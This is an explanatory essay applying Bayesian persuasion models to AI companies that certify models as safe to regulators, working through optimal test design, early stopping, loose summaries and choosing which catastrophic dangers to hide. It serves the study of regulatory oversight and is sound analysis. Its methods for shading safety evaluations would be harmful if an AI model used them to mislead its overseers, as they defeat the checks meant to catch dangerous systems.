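# All-clear signals from senders who want no action taken

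## The sender, the audience and the decision

An all-clear is an announcement that nobody needs to take precautions against some danger, such as a notice that tap water is fit to drink again or that a new drug has no serious side effects. The sender often has a stake in how people respond. A water company would rather not hand out bottled water, and a drug maker would rather keep selling its drug. Economists and game theorists have worked out what such a sender can gain by choosing its tests and words carefully, and how much an audience that knows about the stake can still learn.

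Suppose a company has trained an AI model and will earn money from it only after release. The company tests the model and tells a regulator that the model is safe. The regulator has not seen everything the company saw, but it can block the release. The company is the *sender*, which produces and announces information about a danger. The regulator is the *audience*, which hears the sender and decides whether to *act*, meaning to take the protective step the sender would rather avoid. The opposite of an all-clear is an *alarm*, a message after which the sender expects the audience to act.

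The European Commission has roughly this power. Under the European Union's AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model (European Commission, *Article 93*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) dates the enforcement powers to 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, that a recall was possible "in extreme cases". A customer who may refuse to buy, or a town that may evacuate, is in the same position.

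### When the audience acts

Suppose the model is dangerous if its release would cause a harm that blocking would prevent, and safe otherwise. Before the company speaks, the regulator assigns a probability p, the *prior*, to the model being dangerous. Let p = 0.3.

Blocking costs the regulator C whichever state is the true one: the public goes without a useful product, and the regulator may face a lawsuit. Letting the release go ahead costs nothing if the model is safe and L if it is dangerous, where L is the loss that blocking would have prevented. If the regulator puts the probability of danger at m, then blocking costs C and waiting costs m × L on average. Blocking is cheaper when m × L > C, so the regulator acts when m is above

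t = C / L.

This is the *action threshold*. If C = 1 and L = 10, then t = 0.1, so the regulator blocks the release unless it is at least 90% sure that the model is safe. At the prior of 0.3, waiting has an expected loss of 3 and blocking has a loss of 1, so a regulator that hears nothing blocks the release. At a probability of exactly 0.1 the regulator is indifferent, and by the usual convention it then does what the sender wants.

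The company has a reason to communicate because p is above t. If the regulator had started at p = 0.05, it would have allowed the release without hearing from the company, and no test result could have improved the company's position. The threshold depends on the audience's values as much as on the facts. A regulator that thought a wrongly released model was only twice as bad as a blocked one would have t = 0.5, and would allow the same model's release at p = 0.3 without hearing from the company.

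### Updating on a message

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a rational audience should hold after a message. With two states it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. A prior of 0.3 means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 3/7. The rule is then

odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio,

where the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of that message if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe.

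Suppose the company has a test that is right three times in four, whether the model is dangerous or safe, and announces "safe" whenever the test comes out clean. A dangerous model gets the all-clear a quarter of the time, which is the *false all-clear rate*, q. A safe model gets it three quarters of the time. The likelihood ratio is (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3, so an all-clear lowers the odds of danger from 3/7 to 1/7 and the probability from 0.3 to 0.125. The regulator still blocks, because 0.125 is above the threshold of 0.1.

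The threshold of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1/9, and dividing that by the prior odds of 3/7 gives a likelihood ratio of 7/27, about 0.26. So an all-clear changes this regulator's decision only if it is at most about a quarter as probable when the model is dangerous as when it is safe. The false all-clear rate alone is not enough to tell whether it meets this condition. If a company clears only 10% of dangerous models but also only 10% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its all-clear carries no information.

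Bayes' rule also requires the regulator's average estimate after the test to equal its estimate before the test, so no test can make a rational audience calmer on average. Here the test comes out clean for 60% of models, which leaves the regulator at 0.125, and bad for 40%, which takes it to 0.5625. The weighted average is 0.3, where the regulator started. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that this is the only limit Bayes' rule puts on a sender who may choose any test. They also pointed out that the limit does the sender little harm, because bad news makes no difference when the audience would have decided against the sender anyway. The best all-clear the company can design therefore alarms the regulator about some models in order to reassure it about others.

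### Biased without lying

A *reassurance-biased* sender gains when the audience does not act, even if the danger is real. In the simplest version, the company gets 1 if the release goes ahead and 0 if the regulator blocks it, whatever the state of the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has the opposite bias. Their prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and so leans towards alarm.

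The definition concerns what the sender wants, whether or not it lies. A sender that wants no action can be completely honest and still get its way. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) models a sender whose results all become public at once, and whose only power is to decide when to stop looking.

Suppose the company in the example above can repeat its three-in-four test, with independent results that everyone sees. Each clean result multiplies the odds of danger by 1/3 and each bad one multiplies them by 3, so the odds depend only on how far clean results lead. With a lead of one, the regulator puts the probability of danger at 0.125 and still blocks the release. A lead of two takes the odds to 1/21, a probability of about 0.045, and the regulator allows the release. The company therefore keeps testing until clean results lead by two. If tests are free and unlimited, every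 safe model eventually reaches that lead, and a dangerous model reaches it with probability (1/3)², or one in nine.

Nobody has hidden or faked anything here, and 0.045 is a correct estimate. The decision to stop testing reveals nothing, because the company knows no more than the regulator does. Even so, the regulator's average loss is 0.6 (0.33 from dangerous models that slip through and 0.27 from blocking the others). It could have cut that to 0.3 by insisting on tests until the state was clear. With no tests its loss would have been 1, so it does better with a biased tester than with none. Brocas and Carrillo acknowledge that free and unlimited testing is an idealisation. They also found that the sender's advantage shrinks as the audience's own cost of gathering evidence falls, and disappears when that cost is zero.

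USC's *Too Much Information?* (2008), a university press release about this research, uses the drug maker Merck to illustrate how a firm that has to publish every study it runs can still choose not to run a follow-up trial once the early ones look good. A study published five years after Merck launched its painkiller Vioxx found a significantly higher risk of heart attack. The press release offers no evidence that Merck planned its trials around this option, so the case shows only that the strategy is possible.

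A biased sender can also mislead with a loose summary. Suppose the company runs the test exactly twice and announces that the model "passed safety testing". If that means two clean results, the likelihood ratio is 1/9 and the regulator need not block the model. If it means at least one clean result, 7 in 16 dangerous models pass, as do 15 in 16 safe ones. The likelihood ratio is then 7/15, and the probability of danger is still one in six. A regulator that knows the company is using the looser meaning will block the model. One that wrongly assumes two clean results will not, although the company's statement was true by its own definition. A loose summary works only if the audience does not know the rule behind it, whereas stopping early works even on an audience that understands everything.

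AI developers have this kind of discretion. In the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers take positions on what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these positions as choices. This discretion does not by itself show a bias toward reassurance. In Lena's first example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured the capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, which makes the model look more capable and so more dangerous. Calling a developer reassurance-biased requires evidence about what it gains and which way its choices lean.

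### Three ways to communicate

What an all-clear is worth depends heavily on what stops the sender from shading it.

In the most favourable case, the sender publicly fixes a rule in advance for turning findings into messages and keeps to it, which economists call *commitment*. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019), the sender chooses a test, the audience sees which test was chosen, the test produces a result, and the audience sees the result and then decides. Drug trials come close, because companies must submit the design to the US Food and Drug Administration before they gather data, and a deviation from the design invalidates the study. Because the sender keeps to the rule, the audience can rely on its frequencies. If the rule clears one in nine dangerous models, the audience knows that a dangerous model has exactly a one-in-nine chance of getting an all-clear.

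A sender may instead hold *verifiable evidence*, findings that it can withhold but cannot fake. A developer might show a regulator some genuine test logs and withhold others. The audience can trust that what it sees is true, but can't assume it has seen everything. What it should infer from missing results depends on whether it knows which tests the sender ran.

The sender may instead use *cheap talk*, meaning statements that are free to make and that nobody can check, such as an executive's assurance that the company is confident in its model. The audience can judge such a statement only by the sender's interests, so an all-clear is informative only to the extent that the sender would not also have wanted to give it if the situation were dangerous.

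Actual statements mix these types. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and their results, can contain a threshold the developer announced months earlier, a table of results that an outsider could reproduce, and a paragraph of plain assurance. A regulator's powers can also change a claim's type. Once the EU's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, some claims that were cheap talk become checkable.

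Few companies bind themselves so tightly to a rule, but we begin with commitment because it sets an upper limit on what reassurance can achieve. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a sender gains at least as much under commitment as under any other form of communication with the same rational audience. A company that could break its rule would therefore do no better, and usually worse, if the regulator is rational and knows the company could break it.

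### Where the approach comes from

The mathematics came from work on arms control. According to Kamenica, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of economists between 1966 and 1968 that included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. One worry was that American negotiators' conduct at a series of conferences might reveal the nature of the US arsenal. Aumann and Maschler modelled two players who play the same game repeatedly, where only one of them knows which of two possible games it is. The informed player gains from using its knowledge, but each use reveals something to the opponent. To work out how much the informed player should reveal, they asked which distributions of beliefs it could create in its opponent, and found that it could create any distribution that averaged to the opponent's prior belief. The reports were published in 1995 as a book, *Repeated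 Games with Incomplete Information*, by Aumann and Maschler.

For decades this remained a tool for repeated games. *Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) made the control of public information a subject of its own in economics, but its sender could choose only how many times to repeat one fixed test. Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender choose any test, which made the problem easier to solve and much easier to apply. In their example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By designing the investigation well, a prosecutor gets her to convict 60% of them, although she knows how he designed it.

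Researchers disagree about how close the early work is to the later work. Kamenica and Gentzkow wrote that the equilibria Aumann and Maschler studied implicitly allow for commitment. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, calls that disputable. The informed player in the 1960s model already knows the state when it chooses its moves and cannot bind itself, so it will mix two signals only if both serve it equally well. The designer in the 2011 model chooses a test before anyone knows the state. An AI company that already has its results and is deciding how to describe them to a regulator is closer to the position of the informed player.

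## The best all-clear for the sender when a system is either safe or dangerous

### The prosecutor's investigation

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction and 0 for any acquittal. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law then requires him to report the full outcome.

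Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always finds the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

Suppose instead that a defence lawyer chooses the investigation and wants acquittals. If the judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, she acquits by default and he doesn't need an investigation. If she puts it at 0.7, his best investigation clears all 30 innocent defendants in every 100 and 30 of the 70 guilty ones, so she acquits 60 instead of none. The AI company that wants its model released is in the lawyer's position, but its regulator is harder to satisfy than the judge, who acquits at even odds. The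 regulator allows a release only if the probability of danger is 0.1 or less.

### Deriving the best all-clear

If 90 models are like the one in the running example, where the prior p is 0.3 and the action threshold t is 0.1, then 27 are dangerous and 63 are safe. A regulator that hears nothing blocks all 90.

If p had been at or below t, informing the regulator could only have hurt the company. At p = 0.05, for example, a perfectly accurate test would lead the regulator to block the 5% of models that are dangerous. The company would then do best to run no test, or one whose result cannot change the regulator's decision.

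When p is above t, the company needs only two messages. Suppose it issued several reports and the regulator allowed the release after some of them. The regulator's probability of danger after each of those would be at most 0.1. If the company merged them into one all-clear, the new probability would be an average of the old ones, so it would still be at most 0.1 and the regulator would still allow the release. The company can merge the reports that lead to a block in the same way. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved the general result that a sender never needs more messages than the audience has actions.

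The sender should give every safe model the all-clear. This gets the model released and makes the all-clear more credible, because it lowers the share of dangerous models among those cleared.

The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) solves the prosecutor's problem by starting from a perfectly accurate test and moving innocent defendants into the "convict" pile until moving any more would make the judge acquit. The company can likewise add dangerous models to the pile it clears. If it clears only the 63 safe models, the regulator is certain that every cleared model is safe, which is more certainty than it needs. Adding one dangerous model makes the probability of danger 1/64, or 1.6%, and adding seven makes it 7/70, or exactly 10%. The company stops at seven because an eighth would raise the probability to 8/71, or 11.3%, and the regulator would then block all 71.

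For any p and t, let q be the share of dangerous models that the company clears. The all-clear then has probability (1 − p) + pq, and the probability of danger after hearing it is

pq / (1 − p + pq).

Setting this equal to t and solving for q gives

q = t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t)).

In the running example, q = 0.07 / 0.27 = 7/27, or about 0.26. The company gives the all-clear with probability (1 − p)/(1 − t) = 0.7/0.9, or about 78% of the time, compared with 70% if it told the truth about every model.

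*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) shows why no test could do better than the rule above. It describes persuasion as drawing on a limited supply of probability. An all-clear works only if it leaves the model at least 90% likely to be safe, so at least 0.9 of each unit of probability assigned to the all-clear must come from cases where the model is safe. The prior probability that the model is safe is only 0.7. The company can therefore give a successful all-clear at most 0.7/0.9 of the time, and the rule reaches that limit.

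The formula is easier to remember in odds. q is the odds of danger at the threshold divided by the odds at the prior, here 1/9 divided by 3/7. Because safe models always get the all-clear, q is also the likelihood ratio of the all-clear, which is the weakest evidence that changes the regulator's decision.

The company can clear 26% of dangerous models without randomizing. It could choose tests that catch every dangerous model except those whose danger shows only in, say, tasks lasting several days, provided these make up 26% of the dangerous ones. The regulator sees the list of tests, knows about the gap and still allows the release. Any gap of that size will do as long as a model is simply safe or dangerous, but when some dangers are worse than others, it matters a great deal which ones the tests miss.

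No real test finds the truth every time, but the derivation still holds if, as Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest, we define the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run. "Dangerous" then means that this test would come out bad. A danger that even this test would miss adds to the risk of every release, and no choice of all-clear can reveal it.

### What the regulator gets from it

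Under the company's best rule, all 20 models that get an alarm are dangerous, because raising an alarm on a safe model would needlessly block a release. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed more generally that when the audience takes the action the sender likes least, it is certain that the action is correct. They also showed that the sender never wants to gather more information after either result. After an alarm the model is already known to be dangerous, and after an all-clear a further result could only stop the release.

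The all-clear, by contrast, leaves the regulator with a 0.1 probability of danger, where it is indifferent between acting and not acting. If the probability were lower, the company could clear a few more of the dangerous models and the regulator would still not act. The company that could only repeat its three-in-four test had to overshoot this threshold, leaving the regulator at 0.045, but a company free to choose any test can reach exactly 0.1.

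Aybas and Turkel think that credit ratings before the financial crisis show the same pattern. They cite a 2012 study by Griffin and Tang, which used one major rating agency's internal data on 916 collateralised debt obligations, securities that divide a pool of debt into slices of different risk. On average, 75.5% of each deal was rated AAA, the top rating, although the agency's own model supported only 63.4%. Of the AAA slices issued before April 2007, 1.3% met the agency's published default criterion for that rating, and 92.5% met only the criterion for the rating below. The favourable category was therefore larger than the agency's model supported. But investors who took the published criterion at face value were relying on a rule that the agency was not following, so the figures are at least as consistent with the agency breaking its rule as with it following an optimal one.

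The all-clear is worth nothing to the regulator on average, because it leaves the regulator indifferent between blocking and releasing the model. In the table, a blocked model is a loss of 1 and a released dangerous model is a loss of 10.

| What the regulator learns | Models released | Dangerous models released | Models blocked | Loss on 90 models | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
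| The company's best all-clear or alarm | 70 | 7 | 20 | 20 + 70 = 90 | 1 |
| The truth | 63 | 0 | 27 | 27 | 0.3 |

The equality does not depend on these particular numbers. After an alarm the regulator blocks the release, as it would have without any information. After an all-clear it allows the release, but at a probability of 0.1 it expects to lose as much by allowing it as by blocking it. So in both cases it does as well as if it had blocked everything. The judge doesn't gain either, since she is right about 70% of defendants whether she acquits them all or rules after the prosecutor's investigation.

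Kamenica and Gentzkow found the same result for a firm that decides what kind of trial to offer a customer who would not otherwise buy. The best trial for the firm leaves some customers certain that they don't want the product and makes all the others only barely willing to buy it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman may want to tell some kinds of buyer frankly that a car is wrong for them, because the remaining customers will then trust him more. The firm gets the whole benefit of the trade, and the customers do no better on average than if they had bought nothing.

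The average loss per model is 1 with or without the all-clear, but the all-clear leads to the release of seven dangerous models that would otherwise be held back. The 63 useful models also released make up for this from the regulator's point of view, but not for people who would lose more from a dangerous model than the regulator assumes. If the true loss from a dangerous model were 20 and the regulator still assumed 10, the all-clear would raise the total loss on 90 models from 90 to 160.

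### The same answer from a graph

A graph can also be used to find the optimum, and it shows why the company can gain at all. It plots the company's payoff against m, the probability the regulator assigns to danger. The payoff is 1 for every m up to and including 0.1, and 0 above that.

A test with two results leaves the regulator at one of two probabilities, which must average to the prior, 0.3. If a straight line joins those two points on the graph, the company's average payoff is the line's height at the prior, as Kamenica explains. A perfectly accurate test leaves the regulator at 0 or 1, so the line runs from the top left corner to the bottom right one. Its height at 0.3 is 0.7, because 70% of models are safe. Moving the line's left end to the right along the top of the step raises the line until that end reaches 0.1, where the step drops to the floor. The line from the top of the step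 at 0.1 to the bottom right corner is therefore the highest, and its height at 0.3 is 7/9, or about 0.78.

The drawing also shows how often each message is sent. The prior of 0.3 is 0.2 from the all-clear's point at 0.1 and 0.7 from the alarm's point at 1, so the all-clear must be sent 7 times in 9 for the two points to average to the prior.

Doing this for every possible prior gives a curve called the *concave closure* of the payoff. It is the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards, like a string pulled tight over the top. Here the curve is flat as far as 0.1 and then falls in a straight line to the bottom right corner, where its height at any m is (1 − m)/(1 − t). Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the curve's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff any test can give the sender, and that the sender gains from communicating only where the curve is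 above the graph. To the left of 0.1 the two coincide, so the company has nothing to gain there. For the prosecutor, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the probability of guilt goes from 0 to 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

The gap between string and graph exists because the regulator's decision is all or nothing. If the regulator could instead let a model reach a share 1 − m of its potential users, and the company's profit were proportional to that share, the graph would be a straight line and the string would lie on it. The company would then earn 0.7 on average whatever it tested. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a lobbyist tries to influence a politician who sets a policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist does best with either a study that reveals everything or no study, depending on how closely its interests follow the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow noted that industry-funded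 studies often seem to favour the industry. They inferred that either the audience is not fully rational, the sponsors can distort the results, or the sponsors' interests depend on the policy and the truth in a different way from the lobbyist's.

With two or three states, one can read the best test off a drawing. Kamenica notes that with more states the method still reveals some features of the best test, but not the test itself.

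### How the prior and the threshold change the all-clear

The table gives q, the share of dangerous models that get the all-clear under the sender's best rule.

| Prior (p) | t = 0.01 | t = 0.05 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.474 | no test needed | no test needed |
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.259 | 0.583 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.063 |

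A more cautious audience gets a more informative all-clear. Suppose the regulator used to think that releasing a dangerous model was ten times as bad as blocking a safe one, and now thinks it is 100 times as bad. Its threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and at a prior of 0.3 the false all-clear rate falls from 26% to 2.4%. The company loses little, since its releases fall only from 78% of models to 71%. Of every 90 models, 63 are safe and are released in either case. The company gives up only most of the seven dangerous ones it could release before.

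A more worried audience gets a more informative all-clear, because it needs stronger evidence to cross the same threshold. An audience that thinks danger is fairly unlikely, but not quite unlikely enough to do nothing without a signal, gets a very weak one. At p = 0.1 and t = 0.05, nearly half of all dangerous models pass, which is 4.7% of all models. At p = 0.8 and the same threshold, only 1.1% of all models are both dangerous and cleared. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) gives the general result that, with two states and two actions, the best rule sends the favourable message more often when the favourable state is likelier.

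In every cell of the table where the company needs a test, the regulator's average loss is the same as if it had blocked everything, so a more informative all-clear is no more valuable to it. A regulator with t = 0.01 gets a much stronger all-clear than one with t = 0.1, but it also loses ten times as much from each dangerous model it fails to block. To reduce its average loss, the regulator would have to set a stricter standard in advance, one that demands more certainty than its own losses justify.

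### When the audience keeps some of the gain

The all-clear's zero value to the regulator depends on the company knowing exactly where the regulator stands, the regulator knowing exactly what rule the company uses, and the regulator having no tests of its own. Relaxing any of these assumptions can leave the regulator better off.

The sender in *Data-Driven Persuasion* does not know the audience's prior and can only infer a range for it from the audience's past decisions. A sender that wants to do as well as possible in the worst case designs its rule for the least favourable prior in that range. For example, an AI company might know only that the regulator's prior probability of danger is between 0.3 and 0.5. If the company designs for 0.3 and the prior is actually 0.5, the all-clear lowers the probability of danger only to 0.21 and the regulator blocks everything. So the company designs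 for 0.5 and clears one dangerous model in nine. If the prior is actually 0.3, the all-clear lowers the probability of danger to 0.045, and the regulator's average loss is 0.6 instead of 1.

The regulator can also benefit from its own uncertainty. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies audiences that evaluate the sender's messages from a limited sample. In the prosecutor example, a little of this uncertainty leads the sender to give more information than in the standard result, and the judge is strictly better off.

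A sender judged on a sample of its past all-clears has to leave a margin for bad luck. Suppose the regulator looks back at 20 models that the company cleared and accepts the next all-clear only if at most two of them turned out to be dangerous. Under the company's best rule from before, 10% of cleared models are dangerous, so the expected number is two, but three or more will be dangerous about 32% of the time. Overall, the company would get 53% of its models released instead of 78%. If it cleared only one in nine of its dangerous models, the regulator would reject its all-clear just 6% of the time, and 69% of its models would be released.

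The regulator can also run its own test. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little extra information would help the judge once she has heard the incriminating evidence, because she is then close to changing her decision. The regulator is in the same position after an all-clear. Suppose it has one free test that is right three times in four. At the prior of 0.3 this test could not change the regulator's decision, but after the all-clear it can. A bad result raises the probability of danger from 0.1 to 0.25 and the regulator blocks, while a clean result lowers it to about 0.04. The regulator's average loss on cleared models falls from 1 to 0.55.

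A company that expects this will change its rule. Its best rule is now to clear only 7 in 81 dangerous models, about 9%. An all-clear then lowers the regulator's probability that the model is dangerous to 1/28, and even a bad result on the regulator's own test would raise it only to 0.1. The regulator has no reason to run the test, because it would allow the release whatever the result. The company gets 73% of its models released instead of 78%, and the option to test cuts the regulator's average loss from 1 to 0.53, even though the regulator never uses it. Kamenica reports a general result by Matyskova (2018): one can always describe the outcome as one in which the audience never gathers the extra information, and the threat of doing so never helps the sender. In other settings, though, the threat can leave the audience worse off.

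### The mirror case: a sender who wants action

A sender who wants the regulator to act will raise false alarms instead of giving false all-clears. Suppose a rival firm wants the regulator to block a company's models, and the rival chooses the tests. If the regulator's prior probability of danger is 0.3, it blocks by default and the rival need do nothing. If the prior is 0.05, the regulator releases every model by default, so the rival's best rule is to sound the alarm for every dangerous model and as many safe ones as it can while still getting the regulator to block. The regulator blocks only if the probability of danger after an alarm is at least 0.1, so the rival can sound the alarm for p/t = 0.05/0.1 = 50% of models. Out of 100 models, the regulator would block 50, of which 5 are dangerous and 45 are safe.

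The rival's all-clear is always right, and its alarm leaves the regulator indifferent between releasing and blocking the model. The rival's information doesn't help the regulator either, since the regulator loses 0.5 on average whether it releases everything or follows the rival's alarms. Different people are harmed, though, because the reassurance-biased company gets harmful models released, while the rival keeps 45 harmless ones off the market. In both cases, the audience can fully trust the message that goes against the sender's interest, and should treat the other as just strong enough to sway its decision.

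Police who want drivers to slow down are senders of this second kind. Kamenica describes a model by Lazear (2006) in which a driver decides on each mile of road whether to speed, and the police decide how predictable to make their patrols. Suppose 10 officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and drivers speed unless the chance of a fine is at least 20%. If the officers spread out at random, the chance is 10% everywhere, so everyone speeds. If they always stand in the same places, drivers slow down only on those 10 miles. If the police announce 50 miles and place the officers at random within them, the chance there is 20% and drivers slow down on all 50, although 40 of those miles have no officer.

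### Why a rational audience does not simply ignore the sender

A sensible regulator knows that the company wants the release, but this alone is no reason to disregard its all-clear. The regulator should disregard an all-clear from a company that gives one every time. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) makes the point about the prosecutor: if he always claimed guilt, a rational judge who knew this would ignore the claim, decide on her prior alone and acquit everyone.

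The company can foresee this as well as the regulator can, so it sounds the alarm for 20 of its 27 dangerous models. It loses nothing by sounding those alarms, and they make a safe model nearly four times as likely as a dangerous one to get the all-clear. The company's motive explains why it chose this rule instead of a more accurate one. But once the regulator knows the rule and knows that the company follows it, the regulator learns nothing more about a particular model from the motive. The motive is relevant again if the company might break its rule.

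Part of the objection still holds. A regulator that is exactly indifferent loses nothing by ignoring the all-clear, so the result seems to depend on the convention that it then does what the company wants. The company can remove this doubt with a small change. If it clears 25% of dangerous models instead of 25.9%, the probability of danger after an all-clear is 0.097, and the regulator does slightly better by listening, with an average loss of 0.975 instead of 1. The company's release rate falls by less than a third of a percentage point.

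A regulator that understands the rule and judges its own losses correctly can therefore never do worse on average by listening, because it could always have blocked everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow concluded from this that if audiences systematically lose from a sender's attempts to persuade them, that suggests they are not fully rational. With an all-clear, the losses could also arise because the sender did not follow the rule it announced, and that possibility should be ruled out first.

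## Which dangers are hidden when danger comes in degrees

So far we have assumed that all dangerous models are equally dangerous, but real dangers differ in size. Stopping a model that could help someone build a weapon matters far more to the regulator than stopping one that sometimes gives poor medical advice. The company therefore has to choose which dangerous models to give the all-clear, as well as how many.

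Suppose blocking a model is as bad for the regulator as 2 units of harm, so it blocks any model whose expected harm is above 2. Out of 1,000 models, 600 are safe. If the company released the others, 200 would do minor harm (5 units each), 150 serious harm (20 each) and 50 catastrophic harm (200 each). The average harm across all 1,000 is 14, so a regulator that hears nothing blocks every model.

### A budget made of safe models

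As before, the company needs only one all-clear, and the regulator accepts it if the average harm among the cleared models is at most 2. A safe model's harm is 2 below that limit, so clearing all 600 safe models creates 1,200 units of slack. Clearing a harmful model uses up slack equal to its harm minus 2, which is 3 units for a minor case, 18 for a serious one and 198 for a catastrophic one. With one level of harm, this calculation gives the two-state formula for q.

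Suppose the company gains 1 from every release, whatever the model does afterwards. To clear as many models as it can, it starts with those that use the fewest units. The 200 minor cases use 600 units. The other 600 units cover 33 serious cases, which is 22% of them, and none are left for the catastrophic ones. The company gives the all-clear to 833 models in 1,000, compared with 600 if it told the truth about every model.

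Now suppose that the models with catastrophic potential are also the most capable, and that releasing one is worth 100 to the company. Clearing a catastrophic model gains the company 100 and uses 198 units of slack. That is about 0.51 per unit, compared with 0.33 for a minor case and 0.06 for a serious one. So the company uses its whole slack budget on catastrophic models. This is enough to clear six of the 50, or 12%, and the company flags every minor and serious case.

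| Kind of model | Number | Harm | Slack used per model | Cleared if every release is worth 1 | Cleared if a catastrophic model is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 600 | 0 | adds 2 | 600 | 600 |
| Minor | 200 | 5 | 3 | 200 | 0 |
| Serious | 150 | 20 | 18 | 33 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 50 | 200 | 198 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 833 | 606 |

The regulator accepts both all-clears, and its average loss is 2 in both cases, the same as if it had blocked everything. But 28% of the cleared models are harmful when every release is worth 1, compared with only 1% when a catastrophic model is worth 100. An outsider who counted how often the all-clears were correct would therefore think much better of the company that hides catastrophes.

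The regulator's average loss under that company's all-clear also depends more on how much harm a catastrophe does, which is hard to estimate. If a catastrophe actually causes a loss of 400 instead of 200, the regulator's average loss rises from 2 to 3.2 when the company hides catastrophic models, and stays at 2 when it hides minor and serious ones.

### Gain per unit of audience loss

In general, the sender ranks dangers by its own gain from hiding them divided by the audience's net loss, which is the harm minus the loss from acting. It hides the highest-ranked dangers first and continues until the slack runs out, so it usually hides one kind of danger only in part.

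Suppose the company cleared some serious models while flagging some minor ones. It could flag one of those serious models instead and use the 18 units of slack this frees to clear six minor ones. The regulator would still accept the all-clear, and the company would have five more releases. The company can make a swap like this whenever it clears a danger with a lower ratio and flags one with a higher ratio, so the best rule can't do both.

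Under the rule, the company hides a catastrophic model last, as in the equal-gain case, if the model is worth less than 11 times as much as an ordinary release. Between 11 and 66 times, the company hides catastrophic models before serious ones, so it clears all 200 minor models and uses the remaining 600 units to clear three catastrophic ones. Above 66 times, it hides catastrophic models first.

A company that pays for part of the harm its models cause gains less from hiding dangers, but it may still gain from hiding a catastrophic one. Suppose it must pay a fifth of the harm. It then gains nothing from releasing a model with a minor danger (a benefit of 1 minus a payment of 1) and loses 3 on one with a serious danger (1 − 4), but it still gains 60 from a catastrophic model worth 100 to the company (100 − 40). It would have to pay half the harm from the catastrophic model before that gain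 fell to zero.

### Disclosure as a linear programme

The budget has a mathematical basis. *Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) treats the sender's choice as a linear programme. The sender chooses how often to send each message in each state, maximising its average payoff while keeping the audience willing to follow every message. The problem is linear because the payoff and each condition on the audience's willingness are sums over those frequencies.

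In Kolotilin's example, a school grades students whom an employer may hire. One student in five is good, and the employer hires anyone it thinks at least 50% likely to be good. The employer also interviews students, and the interview gives the right answer with a known probability. The school can give an A, which persuades the employer even after a bad interview, a B, which persuades it only after a good one, or a C, which never does. An A or a B works only if a large enough share of the students who get it are good. Kolotilin calls the school's limited supply of good students a "Bayesian budget constraint".

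Suppose the interview is right 60% of the time. Then 60% of the students given an A must be good, and 40% of those given a B. With 20 good students in every 100, the school can give 33 A's, and all 33 students get jobs, or 50 B's, and 24 get jobs, so it gives A's. If the interview is right 75% of the time, 75% of A students must be good, so the school can give only 27 A's. Only 25% of B students must be good, so it can give 80 B's, and 30 of those students get jobs. The school switches from A's to B's when the interview's accuracy passes about 71%.

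The employer is worse off with the more accurate interview. If the interview is 60% accurate, the employer hires 20 good students and 13 bad ones. If it is 75% accurate, the employer hires 15 of each, which is worth no more to it than hiring nobody. A regulator that tests models itself can also be worse off with a better test, if the test is good enough for the company to rely on a favourable result. Kolotilin found that more precise information can hurt the audience only when the sender can't see that information.

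Kolotilin's ratio ranks grades and, as he notes, requires students to be of only two types, so the ranking of dangers above rests on the swap argument instead. For dangers of many sizes, his paper shows that the best rule is a single cutoff if the sender gains at least as much from a safer case as from a worse one and the audience has no information of its own. Suppose harm is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and blocking a model causes a loss of 2. The company then clears every model with a harm of up to 4, because the average harm of those models is 2. The worst model it clears is twice as harmful as any the regulator would knowingly accept. A catastrophic model worth 100 to the company breaks the assumption about the sender's gains, which is why the company's best rule then has no single cutoff and skips the minor and serious cases.

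### Censorship

Economists call this cutoff rule upper censorship, where "upper" refers to the states that are better for the audience. The sender gives the same message for every state better than the cutoff and reveals the exact state when it is worse. The sender is therefore open about the worst dangers but hides the difference between safe models and moderately dangerous ones.

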